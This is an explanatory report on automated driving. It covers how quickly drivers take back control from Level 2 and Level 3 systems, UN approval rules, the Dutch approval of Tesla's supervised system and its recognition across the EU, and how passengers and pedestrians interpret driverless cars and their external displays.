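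## How drivers take back control

A driver who has been supervising the car, or doing something else, may have to start driving again within seconds. Researchers call this a takeover. A partially automated car may give no warning that a takeover is needed, whereas a conditionally automated car (Level 3) has to alert the driver and allow some time to respond. Most people in experiments respond within a few seconds, but some take much longer, and even quick responses can be poor.

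### The steps of a takeover

Suppose the driver of a Level 3 car is playing a game on a tablet when the car sounds a chime and displays a request to take over. The driver has to:

1. notice the chime and recognise what it means
2. look up at the road
3. put down the tablet and get hands and feet to the controls
4. work out where the other vehicles are and why the car needs help
5. choose whether to brake, change lanes or simply carry on
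6. steer or brake well enough to do it safely

These steps overlap, and the hands often reach the wheel before the driver understands the traffic. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) reviewed 100 articles on takeovers in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. They cite two studies in which the time people needed to get their hands and feet ready hardly changed between situations, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex.

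A driver can have a firm grip on the wheel and still not know whether there is a car in the next lane. Understanding the traffic takes longer when there is more of it, especially for a driver who has lost track of it. In an experiment by Körber's group, young drivers with no secondary task took over in an average of 2.6 seconds in light traffic and 3.5 seconds in heavy traffic.

Takeover time usually means the time from the request, or from the first sign of a hazard, to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. It doesn't measure how well the driver then steers or brakes.

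### With and without a request

A supervising driver in a Level 2 car gets a request to take over only if the car detects that it has a problem. Otherwise, the first sign of trouble may be the hazard itself or the car's failure to slow down for it.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found an average takeover time of 2.1 seconds at Level 2, compared with 2.8 seconds at Level 3 and above. The Level 2 participants were responsible for watching the road, were less likely to have a secondary task and generally faced a collision sooner, so their shorter average time does not mean that Level 2 is safer. An owner looking at a phone in a Level 2 car has no takeover request to respond to and is not paying the attention that those participants were.

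Eriksson's thesis, *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, describes experiments in which automation stopped without notice. In one, more than a third of drivers did not regain control after their adaptive cruise control failed. In another, drivers took 10 to 15 seconds to resume control after the automation switched off without a takeover request.

Drivers who get a request also know that the car needs help, so they have less reason to wait for it to act, as many people did on Volvo's test track.

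### How far the car travels in the meantime

At 130 km/h, a car covers about 36 metres a second. To request that the driver take over 5 seconds before reaching a broken-down lorry, the car has to detect the lorry from 180 metres away. A 10-second warning requires detecting it from 360 metres, unless another vehicle or a traffic service has already reported it.

The table shows how hard the driver would have to brake to stop in time, assuming the car keeps its speed until the driver acts.

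| Warning | Takeover time | Distance left | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 2 s | 108 m | 6.0 m/s² |
| 5 s | 3 s | 72 m | 9.0 m/s² |
| 10 s | 3 s | 253 m | 2.6 m/s² |
| 10 s | 8 s | 72 m | 9.0 m/s² |

Braking at 9 m/s² is close to the limit for most cars on a dry road. A driver who uses 8 of the 10 seconds available has 2 seconds left, the same as a driver who uses 3 of 5.

Lower speeds help in two ways. At 65 km/h, the car covers half as much ground as at 130 km/h while the driver gets ready to take over, and its braking distance is a quarter as long.

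### Five seconds or seven

Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *Take over!*, put 32 BMW employees in a simulated car that drove itself at 120 km/h while they did a visually demanding task on a tablet. The researchers told them the system was flawless and needed no monitoring unless it made a request. After about 14 minutes, the vehicle ahead swerved and revealed an accident blocking the lane, and at that moment the car asked the driver to take over. Half the drivers had 5 seconds before reaching the accident and half had 7. The middle lane was empty.

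A comparison group of 13 people drove the same route by hand, without a warning tone. The researchers excluded four people from the automated groups because the accident had caught their attention.

| Average | 5 seconds | 7 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first braking | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| Time to first steering | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Peak acceleration after the request | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
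| Peak acceleration when driving by hand | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

Drivers given two extra seconds used more than one of those seconds to get ready to act. Peak acceleration includes braking and swerving, so high values mean a violent manoeuvre. Three drivers in the 5-second group stopped unnecessarily or swerved onto the hard shoulder. In both groups, only a few of the drivers who changed lanes looked over their shoulder first. The others could have hit a car in their blind spot if one had been there.

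Many later experiments allowed about 7 seconds, and Eriksson's thesis cites this experiment as evidence that drivers need at least that long. But people who had 7 seconds to take over still manoeuvred more violently than people driving manually who had only 5. The differences were statistically significant, but the exact ratios are unreliable because the manual groups had only eight and five people.

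Drivers seem to need less time just to get past a hazard. In an experiment described by iMotions, few drivers who were watching a video handled the hazard safely with 2 seconds' notice, but most did with 5 or 8.

### When nothing is urgent

In everyday use, most requests to take control would probably come before something routine, such as a motorway exit. *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) studied this case with 26 people in a simulator at 70 mph. Every 30 to 45 seconds, the car prompted them to take control or give it back. There was no hazard or deadline, and the researchers told participants to act only when they felt it was safe. Participants had no other task on one drive and read a magazine on another.

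| Takeover time | No other task | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 4.6 s | 6.1 s |
| Fastest | 2.0 s | 3.2 s |
| Slowest | 25.8 s | 21.0 s |

The slowest response, 26 seconds, came from a driver who was not reading. That driver may have been waiting for a good moment to take over, and so may not have needed that long. But a driver who expects to choose the moment may also take their time when only 10 seconds are available.

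The researchers also reminded people that they were responsible for driving safely even while the car was driving. A real Level 3 driver does not have that duty and might be slower to respond.

### What changes takeover time

Across the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues combined, the average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but averages for particular groups ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The table gives the effect of changing one condition within an experiment. Each of the last three rows is based on five or fewer studies.

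| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| A longer time allowance | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device | +1.33 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Sound instead of a visual request only | −1.41 s |
| Request the driver could anticipate | −0.54 s |

Drivers who have more time to take back control take longer to do so, for instance because they check their mirrors or adjust their seat. A short takeover time can therefore indicate an emergency, and Zhang and colleagues advise engineers not to treat it as a goal in itself. They also recommend banning handheld tasks wherever an urgent takeover is possible.

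Age had no consistent effect. Older people may compensate for slower reactions by driving more cautiously, though few studies have included anyone over 80.

The evidence is mixed on how traffic affects takeover time. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took about half a second longer to take over when other vehicles were around. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time*, which covers 51 studies, instead associates heavier traffic with shorter takeover times. Traffic gives the driver more to check, but it can also make a situation feel more urgent.

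### Why averages mislead

If a carmaker allowed only enough time for the average driver to take over, a large share of drivers would not have enough. Takeover times have a long tail of slow responses, and two groups with the same average can differ greatly in that tail. The two invented groups below both average 3 seconds, but times vary more in the second. Both follow a log-normal distribution, a common shape for reaction times.

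| Warning | Too slow in the consistent group | Too slow in the varied group |
|---|---|---|
| 7 s | 1 in 680 | 1 in 23 |
| 10 s | 1 in 64,000 | 1 in 95 |

If a million drivers each got one urgent request a year to take back control, with a 10-second warning, drivers like those in the varied group would respond too late more than 10,000 times a year, compared with about 16 times for drivers like those in the consistent group. Neither group includes anyone who has fallen asleep.

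Neville Stanton, who worked on the 2017 experiment, said in the University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) that the challenge was "accommodating the full range of response times". Experiments with 20 or 30 people can't show how slow the slowest driver in 10,000 is. Many also leave out people who never responded, which makes the reported averages too low.

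### How experiments may flatter drivers

Most people in these studies know the researchers are interested in how they take over. Many practise taking over beforehand or do it several times, and the second attempt is about a second faster than the first. By contrast, a car owner's first urgent request to take over might come after months of uneventful trips. The people in the 2017 experiment got a request of some kind at least every 45 seconds, which makes their slow responses more striking.

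Simulators may make people slower to take over, because nobody can get hurt. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four companies had recorded in real vehicles, less than half the average in the experiments. But those drivers may not resemble ordinary owners. Google's records, which Eriksson's thesis cites separately, came from professional test drivers, who averaged 0.84 seconds.

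### Estimating how much time a driver needs

Liang and colleagues propose that the car adjust its warning to the driver:

$$\text{time allowance} = \text{predicted takeover time} + \text{buffer}$$

If the car adds a 4-second buffer to the time a driver would need to take over, a driver who is looking at the road and needs 3 seconds gets 7 seconds of warning, while one who is reading and needs 6 gets 10. Always giving the longest possible warning could backfire, because a driver who sees nothing wrong may treat an early request as a false alarm. If the car detects a problem only 7 seconds ahead, it can't give the distracted driver 10 seconds unless it slows down.

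*A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation* (Jeevanandam and Jain, 2026) suggests that a driver who trusts the car too much may need a longer warning. The paper's method estimates a range, rather than a single value, for each of the driver's trust, perceived risk and workload. Suppose a model of the driver predicts trust between 0.65 and 0.90, and the driver then reports 0.70, which could be wrong by 0.10 either way. The report puts trust between 0.60 and 0.80, so the system keeps the overlap, 0.65 to 0.80, and uses that range for its next update.

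In a simulator test with 20 people, these ranges were consistent with the data at least 75% of the time for most participants. They also helped predict whether a person would have the automation on up to a minute later. But the experiment did not measure takeovers, and the simulated car never made an error. Nobody knows yet whether such estimates predict how quickly or how well someone would respond to a request to take over.

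A driver's posture might also indicate whether they are ready to take over. The US Department of Transportation's *Driving Simulation Study Recommended Tailored Human–Machine Interface Design and User Education* (2026) summarises a 2025 study of 12 people in their twenties. At Level 3 they shifted their bodies in preparation for taking over, and their steering became more variable. The study is too small to show that a car could use posture to detect readiness.

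### What UN Regulation 157 requires

Many countries approve Level 3 motorway systems under *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023). It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, with a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original version limited these systems to 60 km/h. Since January 2023, the regulation has allowed speeds up to 130 km/h and automatic lane changes, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*.

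The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand". The car must issue one before a planned event, such as leaving the motorway, and for unplanned events such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings. As soon as it does, it must switch off whatever the driver was watching on the car's own displays. This stops a film on the centre screen, but the driver may still be looking at a phone or a magazine.

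If the driver does not take over, the car must perform a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which can bring it to a stop in its own lane or on the hard shoulder, depending on the system and the road. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake or swerve without relying on the driver.

An approved Level 3 car therefore depends less on the driver's fast reactions than many experiments imply. In Gold's simulator, the driver had to avoid the crashed vehicles, but the regulation would require the car to avoid them if it safely could, whether or not the driver responded.

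But a car that stops in a motorway lane because its driver is asleep may be hit from behind.

### Level 3 cars on sale

Level 3 has retreated from the market in 2026. Mercedes-Benz launched Drive Pilot in the United States in late 2023, on the S-Class and the electric EQS. It let drivers look away in motorway traffic jams at up to 40 mph, according to Slashdot's *Mercedes Temporarily Scraps Its Level 3 'Eyes-off' Driving Feature*. In January 2026, Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* reported that Mercedes had temporarily withdrawn it. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* attributes the withdrawal to rising costs, limited usefulness and supplier changes, not a safety failure.

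The revised S-Class has a supervised "Level 2++" system in the United States instead. Mercedes told WardsAuto that it is working on a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph.

BMW has made a similar change. In April 2026, S&P Global Mobility (2026) referred to BMW's "former" Personal Pilot L3 and described a hands-off Level 2 system that works at up to 130 km/h and costs a fraction as much. S&P expects Level 3 to remain a niche until at least 2030. In early December 2026, American buyers apparently still could not buy a Level 3 car.

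Low speed made Drive Pilot's handovers easier, since a car at 40 mph travels only about 180 metres in 10 seconds. It also meant drivers could use the system only in a jam and had to take over whenever traffic cleared.

### Does Level 3 solve the supervision problem?

At Level 3, the driver doesn't have to keep watching for rare failures. The car has to detect when it reaches its limits, alert the driver to take over, and stop if the driver doesn't respond. A slow response should therefore usually end in an awkward stop instead of a crash.

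Critics can reply that the handover concentrates the difficulty of driving in a few seconds. Takeover requests tend to come when driving is hardest, such as in roadworks or heavy rain, and the driver may not have looked at the road for half an hour. Drivers also get less practice when the car does the driving. Jeevanandam and Jain warn that takeover requests may fail to protect drivers who trust the car so much that they stop paying attention.

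Safety depends largely on whether the car reliably detects that it needs help. If it does, and can stop somewhere safe, the handover mainly affects comfort and traffic flow. But if glare blinds a camera and the software doesn't detect the problem, the car won't ask the driver to take over, and unlike at Level 2, nobody has a duty to be watching.

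## Designs and approval rules that keep the driver involved

A driver monitoring system can respond only after the driver's attention has lapsed. A carmaker can also design the automation so that the driver still does some of the driving, or restrict it to conditions where a lapse does less harm. Such designs usually reduce comfort or performance somewhat. European authorities must approve a system before it goes on sale and can insist on some of these measures, while American carmakers largely decide for themselves.

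### Sharing the steering

A driver overtaking a wide lorry may want to move over slightly within the lane. With cooperative steering, the driver can do this by turning the wheel gently, and the automation stays on. In cars without it, the same movement switches off the steering assistance.

IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes an online survey of 1,260 owners who regularly used one of four systems. IIHS had tested how each system responded when the driver steered gently from one side of the lane to the other.

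| System | Response to gentle steering | Hands |
|---|---|---|
| Ford BlueCruise | Keeps helping, and the driver chooses the position in the lane | Off on some roads |
| Nissan and Infiniti ProPILOT Assist | Keeps helping, and the driver chooses the position in the lane | On |
| General Motors Super Cruise | Stops, then resumes once the car is back in the centre and the driver stops steering | Off on some roads |
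| Tesla Autopilot | Stops until the driver switches it on again | On |

The owners watched videos filmed from the driver's seat of their own make of car, with the automation on. In one, the road was clear. In another, the car overtook a pickup and trailer whose left wheels were touching the lane line. In the third, the pickup and trailer weaved in and out of their lane before the car overtook them. The owners then said whether they would steer to one side or put their hands on the wheel. The table compares owners of the cooperative systems (Ford and Nissan) with the other owners.

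| Video | Would steer to one side | Would keep hands off the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Clear road | 36% more likely | About the same |
| Steady pickup | 26% more likely | 40% less likely |
| Weaving pickup | 29% more likely | 48% less likely |

These differences are relative. For example, if 30% of the Tesla and General Motors owners would have kept their hands off the wheel beside the steady pickup, 18% of the Ford and Nissan owners would have done so.

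Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, suggested that drivers may be reluctant to steer if they have to switch the system back on each time. But most owners of each of the four systems thought that theirs stayed on when they steered, so few can have consciously avoided steering for this reason. Mueller thinks the design may influence drivers without their realising it; they might have learned to leave the wheel alone.

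The survey measured what people said they would do, and it compared owners of different cars. Nissan buyers may already be more inclined to steer than Tesla buyers. In IIHS's earlier survey, ProPILOT Assist users were far less likely than Autopilot or Super Cruise users to treat their car as self-driving. A stronger test would have the same drivers use one car, with cooperative steering on for some trips and off for others.

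Cooperative steering also can't help a driver who doesn't use it. Both cars in the fatal BlueCruise crashes had it, but the NTSB found that neither driver was using it as intended just before impact.

### A looser hold on the lane

To make shared steering easy, engineers can reduce the force a driver needs to overrule the car. This is why the hands-on systems that Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura described keep less precisely to the middle of the lane. A simplified model illustrates the trade-off. Suppose the steering motor pushes the car back towards the centre of the lane with a torque proportional to its distance from the centre:

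$$\tau = kx$$

Here *x* is the distance in metres, and *k* is the stiffness of the steering. With *k* at 10 newton metres per metre, a driver who wants to stay 0.3 metres off centre has to apply 3 newton metres. With *k* at 4, the driver needs only 1.2. But a gust of wind equivalent to 1 newton metre would push the stiff car 10 centimetres off centre and the soft one 25. (The numbers are invented, and real systems can correct for a steady wind.)

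The driver of a car with looser steering gets a less polished ride and has to keep making small corrections, which give the driver a reason to watch the road. The NTSB notes that looser steering helps keep drivers engaged only in hands-on systems. A driver who has let go of the wheel can't feel it move and isn't making corrections.

### Limits on roads and speeds

After the Williston crash, the NTSB asked six carmakers to prevent their systems from working on unsuitable roads, rather than just tell drivers where the systems work. It regards Ford's Blue Zones as a good example, because a driver cannot use hands-free mode on an unsuitable road by mistake. However, drivers lose hands-free mode when they leave a zone, and the carmaker has to keep its maps up to date. Ford's hands-on mode is not restricted to these zones.

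Speed limits are harder to build in, because many drivers want to keep up with faster traffic. Ford offers a version of cruise control that reads the speed limit from signs and maps, but drivers did not have to use it with BlueCruise, and they could set it to allow up to 20 mph above the limit. In the Philadelphia roadworks, where the limit was 45 mph, that setting would have allowed 65 mph. The Ford was travelling at 72 mph. At 65 mph, by a rough calculation, the driver would have had the stopped car in clear view for only about half a second longer, much less than she would have gained at 45 mph.

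The NTSB suggests that a car could allow less speeding in roadworks, or require more of the driver's attention there. It also calls the 113 mph maximum in hands-on mode "clearly excessive", because automatic emergency braking cannot be expected to cope at that speed. Ford would lose little by lowering the maximum, at least in countries where driving that fast is illegal.

### Automatic braking and lockouts

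The NTSB recommends that Ford keep automatic emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use. Drivers who find the braking oversensitive would then have to accept it or stop using BlueCruise. The change would not have prevented either fatal crash, because the braking was already enabled in both cars and did not respond. Automatic braking can only limit the harm when the driver has missed something, and it does not keep the driver involved.

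Locking drivers out of steering assistance after they repeatedly ignore warnings may deter misuse, but a driver who ignored the warnings because of drowsiness may then drift out of the lane. A lockout would be safer if the car also urged the driver to stop and kept its emergency lane-keeping on.

### UN Regulation 171

Regulation 171 sets requirements for Level 2 systems, termed driver control assistance systems in the regulation. The Department for Transport distinguishes systems that wait for the driver to start or confirm a manoeuvre, such as a lane change, from those that start it themselves. Waiting for the driver gives the driver a small task and ensures that they know what the car is about to do. It can also become tedious in a city, where the car may have to turn or change lanes every few hundred metres.

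The regulation is changing as carmakers automate more. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety organisation in Brussels, objected to the 02 series of amendments, which would expand the framework. ETSC argued in *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) that Tesla's system seemed to go beyond even those amendments.

Tesla therefore also relied on Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law. According to Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency, this procedure for bringing new technology to market lets one country's authority approve a system that existing rules do not fully cover. Until EU members vote on the approval, it is valid only in that country and any others that choose to recognise it. Ford used the same article to get approval for BlueCruise.

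### The Dutch approval

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) on 10 April 2026, after more than 18 months of assessment. Electrek (2026) reports that the testing programme covered over 1.6 million kilometres on EU roads, more than 13,000 rides with customers and over 4,500 test-track scenarios. Tesla also submitted documents on more than 400 requirements.

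The approval lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, including in towns. RDW says sensors check that drivers' eyes are on the road and their hands are free to take over immediately, so drivers can't read a newspaper. An inattentive driver gets a series of warnings and, if they don't respond, is temporarily locked out of the system. According to Popa, drivers must also complete a tutorial and pass a quiz before they first switch the system on. Passing the quiz doesn't show that a driver will still follow the rules after six months of uneventful driving.

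In April, RDW called the system safer than other driver assistance systems because it monitors the driver continuously and strictly. In June, RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* described it only as "at least as safe as" the others. According to the same document, RDW carried out more than 1,000 test runs of its own over 3,000 hours, on test tracks, in busy cities and in extreme weather. It also compared data from test vehicles using the system with data from recent Teslas without it, and checked Tesla's statistical analysis.

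That comparison is hard to assess without knowing who drove the test vehicles. Trained test drivers would probably supervise the car more closely than owners would.

RDW also reported that nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with the system available, without any "relevant incidents". That averages about 600 kilometres per car, so most owners were still new to the system. Western European countries typically record only a few road deaths per billion kilometres, so one would expect no fatal crashes in 24 million kilometres with or without the system. The reports Tesla must now send RDW monthly instead of yearly may provide more useful evidence.

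### The confidential safety file

Outsiders cannot check most of this because the assessment has been confidential at Tesla's request since 2024, as Popa reports. RDW says it cannot always publish details because manufacturers give it commercially sensitive information. It has also denied that Tesla supplied misleading data, according to NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026).

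In a letter for national transport ministers, ETSC argued that no public evidence supports RDW's claim that correct use of the system improves road safety. It added that independent research had found no benefit from this kind of assistance beyond what the crash-avoidance technology already required by EU law provides. ETSC also cited the American investigations of Tesla's system over red-light running and failures to warn drivers of poor visibility.

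RDW replies to the last point that European cars run different software, so the American version is not comparable. This may well be true, but outsiders cannot judge how much the differences matter while the file is not public. Tesla has a reasonable interest in protecting its software designs, but RDW could probably publish how often drivers in the tests looked away, ignored warnings or had to correct the car, since a competitor would learn little from those figures.

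### Recognition by other countries

Lithuania was the first country to recognise the Dutch approval, and Estonia followed in May. By 21 November 2026, the system was legal in 12 EU countries: the Netherlands, Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark, Belgium, Slovenia, Slovakia, the Czech Republic, Croatia, Latvia, Finland and Italy (Herger, 2026, *Italy Becomes the 12th European Country to Approve Tesla's FSD*).

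Popa notes that the first five countries to follow the Netherlands did no tests of their own. Their roads and drivers may differ from Dutch ones, and it is less clear who watches for problems there. ETSC reports that a Swiss official asked RDW in July whether it would analyse the monitoring data for these countries, and RDW replied that it would contact the national authorities if something happened. ETSC wants independent investigators to examine crashes and publish their findings, as they do in aviation, because a software fault affects every car that runs the same version.

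Other governments have bargained over the design. The approved system originally let drivers set a speed up to 50% above the limit. Besides the name change, Germany wanted Tesla to cut this margin to 10% in return for its support. RDW approved the reduction on 3 November. The margin will also reset to zero every time the driver starts the car, according to 凤凰网's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026). On a street with a 50 km/h limit, the highest setting falls from 75 to 55 km/h, which nearly halves the braking distance.

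EU members may vote on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 countries, with 65% of the EU's population between them. The 12 countries and Germany have less than half of the population, so Tesla will almost certainly need other large countries. France is among the countries that have questioned the speed margin. Jakobi reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the European Commission has confirmed it requires further safety changes before any EU-wide approval.

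### No design guidelines in the United States

In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator investigates after the cars are on the road. The Department of Transportation has issued four versions of its policy on automated vehicles, but the NTSB points out that they cover only Levels 3 to 5. Makers of Level 2 systems have no federal guidelines on whether to allow cooperative steering, which roads to exclude or what top speed to set.

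Ratings do not fully make up for this. Since 2024, Euro NCAP has tested how a car's cruise control responds to a stationary vehicle at speeds up to 130 km/h. The NTSB found no American equivalent from the government, IIHS or Consumer Reports. It has asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines that would also cover how to design systems that keep drivers engaged. These would be voluntary, but the industry came to accept NHTSA's voluntary guidelines on distracting screens as a reference.

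The American approach lets carmakers release improvements sooner, but drivers then discover some of the faults. European approval can catch a poor design earlier, as the change to Tesla's speed margin suggests, although that change came seven months after Dutch drivers began using the system.

### Hands on the wheel or eyes on the road

The argument for allowing hands-free driving with a camera that monitors the driver is that drivers detect hazards by looking. Drivers may hold the wheel only to satisfy a sensor, and reminders to hold it did not noticeably reduce crashes on Volvo's test track. Many drivers also ignore or misunderstand the rule to keep their hands on the wheel. The Department for Transport cites a survey in which about 20% of people wrongly thought that drivers could take their hands off the wheel while Autopilot was on.

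One argument for keeping hands on the wheel is that it affects how drivers see their role. The same review describes a simulator study of Renault employees by Cahour and colleagues (2021), in which drivers felt responsible for the car when their hands were on the wheel and more like passengers when they were off. But 38% of the hands-on group did not realise that the system could switch itself off when it could not cope, so feeling responsible had not given them a good understanding of the car. Holding the wheel also saves the time needed to reach for it.

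The review is inconclusive and calls for more research on how hands-off driving affects trust and readiness to take over. Only one of its 59 studies took place in Britain. RDW's rule is a compromise that lets drivers release the wheel but requires them to keep their hands free.

A camera seems better for checking whether the driver is supervising, while a wheel that yields to light steering gives the driver more to do. A carmaker could use both, but would have to give up the hands-free driving many customers pay for. BlueCruise has a hands-on and a hands-free mode, so researchers could have the same people drive in each mode on a test track and measure how soon they respond to a hazard the car has missed.

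## How passengers and other road users read a driverless car

A passenger in a driverless taxi does not have to watch the road, but still needs to know when to stay seated, get out or call for help. People outside have to predict what the car will do next without a driver who can make eye contact or wave them across.

### What passengers see and hear

Screens in a Waymo show a simplified picture of the vehicles and people the car has detected and its planned path. Short messages give the reason for some stops, such as a red light or a pedestrian. Passengers can contact support staff or ask the car to pull over. Other remote staff can advise the car in confusing situations, such as a blocked lane, but the car still drives itself.

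*A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) describes a usability test with nine participants in which a hidden person simulated the automation. The participants expected a screen with basic information about the trip and the car's status, a way to talk to the car, and an easy way out in an emergency. A test this small can identify what people want, but it can't measure how much those features help.

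A blind passenger may be unable to tell whether a driverless car has stopped at a red light, broken down or reached the end of the trip, so a spoken explanation can determine whether they open the door into traffic. In *Designing for Dignity while Driving* (2025), blind and low-vision people described trusting taxi drivers and strangers as part of daily life, which made a driverless car feel less foreign to some of them. Their trust had limits, though, and the study concludes that it depends on timely explanations and consistent behaviour from the car.

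### Comfort, trust and safe behaviour

A passenger who knows why the car has stopped will probably feel calmer but may not be safer. The overlays in Colley's studies improved people's awareness of the traffic, and the advance explanations in Kraus's experiments kept participants' trust steady, but neither result shows that a passenger would behave more safely.

A passenger may take a smooth ride as evidence that the car detects hazards well, as some drivers did on Volvo's test track. This mistake matters little for passengers, because they don't have to respond to hazards.

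Passengers in a driverless car still make a few decisions that affect safety, such as whether to wear a seat belt, stay in a car that has stopped in traffic, or look before opening a door. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for IIHS, examined driverless car crashes serious enough that a person might have reported them to the police. Of the 33 Waymos in these crashes that were carrying passengers, five had at least one passenger without a belt. Without figures for belt use on ordinary trips or in other taxis, nobody can say whether driverless cars make passengers careless. An experiment could have a car stop unexpectedly in its lane, with and without an explanation, and count how many passengers unbuckle or reach for the door.

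### What the car's movement signals

Pedestrians and drivers have long judged what a vehicle will do next mainly by how it moves. A car that slows early and stops well short of a crossing seems to be giving way, while one that creeps up to the line seems about to go.

Suppose a car travelling at 30 mph has to stop for a pedestrian. If it brakes gently, at 2 m/s², it needs about 45 metres and the pedestrian can see it slowing for 6.7 seconds. If it brakes twice as hard, it can start braking 22 metres later, but the pedestrian has only 3.4 seconds to notice. Braking early delays the passenger by less than 2 seconds.

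Other drivers can take advantage of a car that is too ready to give way. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) compares how cars from Waymo and Lyft dealt with human drivers at junctions without traffic lights. Drivers were more likely to force the Lyft cars to yield, often making them brake harder. Waymo's encounters looked more like those between two human drivers, probably because its cars drove more like people. Unexpected caution can also confuse other drivers and provoke some into driving aggressively, according to the study.

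### Lights and text on the outside

Engineers have proposed replacing the driver's nod or wave with lights, text and projections on the outside of the car. Researchers call these displays external human–machine interfaces. Some describe what the car is doing ("Braking"), and others instruct the pedestrian ("Walk").

Some signal to pedestrians may be useful. *Importance of Instruction for Pedestrian–Automated Driving Vehicle Interaction* (2021) describes a road-crossing experiment in which people found it harder to understand what was happening, felt less safe and hesitated more when they faced an automated car without a display than when they faced a car with a driver. The paper proposes teaching pedestrians what the displays mean, but a carmaker can't teach every child or tourist who might step into the road.

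Most experiments use a single car, but a pedestrian on a wide street has to deal with several. In *Are eHMIs always helpful?*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) put 45 people aged 20 to 28 in a virtual street where automated cars approached in two lanes at about 14 km/h. Only the cars in one lane gave way. In each lane, the cars displayed no text, text about themselves ("Braking" or "Driving") or an instruction ("Walk" or "Stop").

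The table gives the average wait before crossing and the average safety margin in the nearer lane. The safety margin is the time between the pedestrian leaving a car's path and the car getting there.

| Cars with text | Wait | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7 s | 2.6 s |
| Near lane, describing the car | 8.9 s | 1.7 s |
| Near lane, instructing the pedestrian | 7.6 s | 1.8 s |
| Far lane, either kind | 9.1–9.5 s | about 2.0 s |
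| Both lanes | 13.4–15.0 s | 1.2–1.9 s |

Text in one lane helped people decide sooner, but they crossed with less time to spare. Many studies would count the faster decisions as a success. With text in both lanes, people waited longer than with no text and still had less time to spare. The researchers treat a margin under 1.5 seconds as a serious conflict.

### When "Walk" applies to only one lane

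The displays also changed where pedestrians looked before crossing. When no car had text, they spent 17% of their car-watching time on cars in the far lane. That share rose to 27% when only the far-lane cars displayed instructions, and to 34% when those cars displayed text about themselves. Pedestrians need to check the far lane, but the near-lane cars reach them first. People who looked more at the far lane were more likely to have a serious conflict in the near one.

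Ye and colleagues counted a person as misled if they spent unusually little time both looking at the cars that were not stopping and waiting for them, compared with trials in which the cars giving way had no text. The next table covers trials in which the far-lane cars gave way and the near-lane cars did not.

| Text on the near-lane cars | Misled by "Walk" in the far lane | Misled by "Braking" in the far lane |
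|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 11% |
| "Driving" | 9% | 7% |
| "Stop" | 47% | 11% |

When the near-lane cars showed no text, "Walk" misled 24 of the 45 people and "Braking" misled five. A pedestrian can easily take "Walk" as a judgement about the whole road, although the car's software controls only that car. Adding "Stop" to the near-lane cars hardly helped, perhaps because people then had to choose between two contradictory instructions.

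Text that describes what the car is doing, such as "Braking", is not always safer than text that tells pedestrians what to do, such as "Walk". When the near-lane cars gave way and the far-lane cars did not, the result depended on whether the far-lane cars also had text. Without it, "Walk" misled 42% of people and "Braking" misled 16%. With it, "Walk" misled only 4%, while "Braking" misled about 30%.

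Participants nevertheless rated the instructions as more useful and satisfying than the descriptions. Drivers in Koo's simulator experiment also preferred a message that was not the safest.

Being misled here means looking and waiting too little, not being hit. The participants were young, nearly all were postgraduates, and the researchers had told them to pay attention to the text. People on a real street might ignore it, or look around more because a mistake could injure them. But the experiment gives a good reason not to put "Walk" on a car that shares the road with others.

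### A stop the driver behind did not expect

At 4:45 p.m. one day in December 2025, a Waymo carrying a passenger was waiting at a red light in Austin, Texas, with a pickup truck directly behind it. According to Waymo's report to NHTSA (2025), the light turned green, the traffic ahead moved off, and the Waymo went a short distance before stopping because it had detected a possible emergency vehicle nearby. The pickup moved forward and hit it from behind. The passenger reported a minor injury.

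The pickup driver had a green light, and the car ahead had started to move. Unless the driver had heard a siren, nothing suggested that the car would stop again. The report does not establish whether there was an emergency vehicle.

An invented example shows how little time such a driver might have. Suppose the pickup is waiting 2 metres behind the Waymo. The Waymo accelerates at 1.5 m/s² for two seconds, then brakes to a stop in one more second, travelling 4.5 metres in total. The pickup sets off one second after the Waymo and accelerates at the same rate. If its driver brakes hard 1.5 seconds after the Waymo starts braking, the pickup stops about 60 centimetres short. If the driver takes 2 seconds, perhaps because they were looking at the traffic light, the pickup hits the Waymo at about 10 mph before the driver brakes.

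The driver behind is generally responsible for leaving enough room, and stopping for an emergency vehicle is normally lawful. But a human driver who heard a distant siren might have rolled forward and pulled to the side, which the driver behind could have anticipated more easily.

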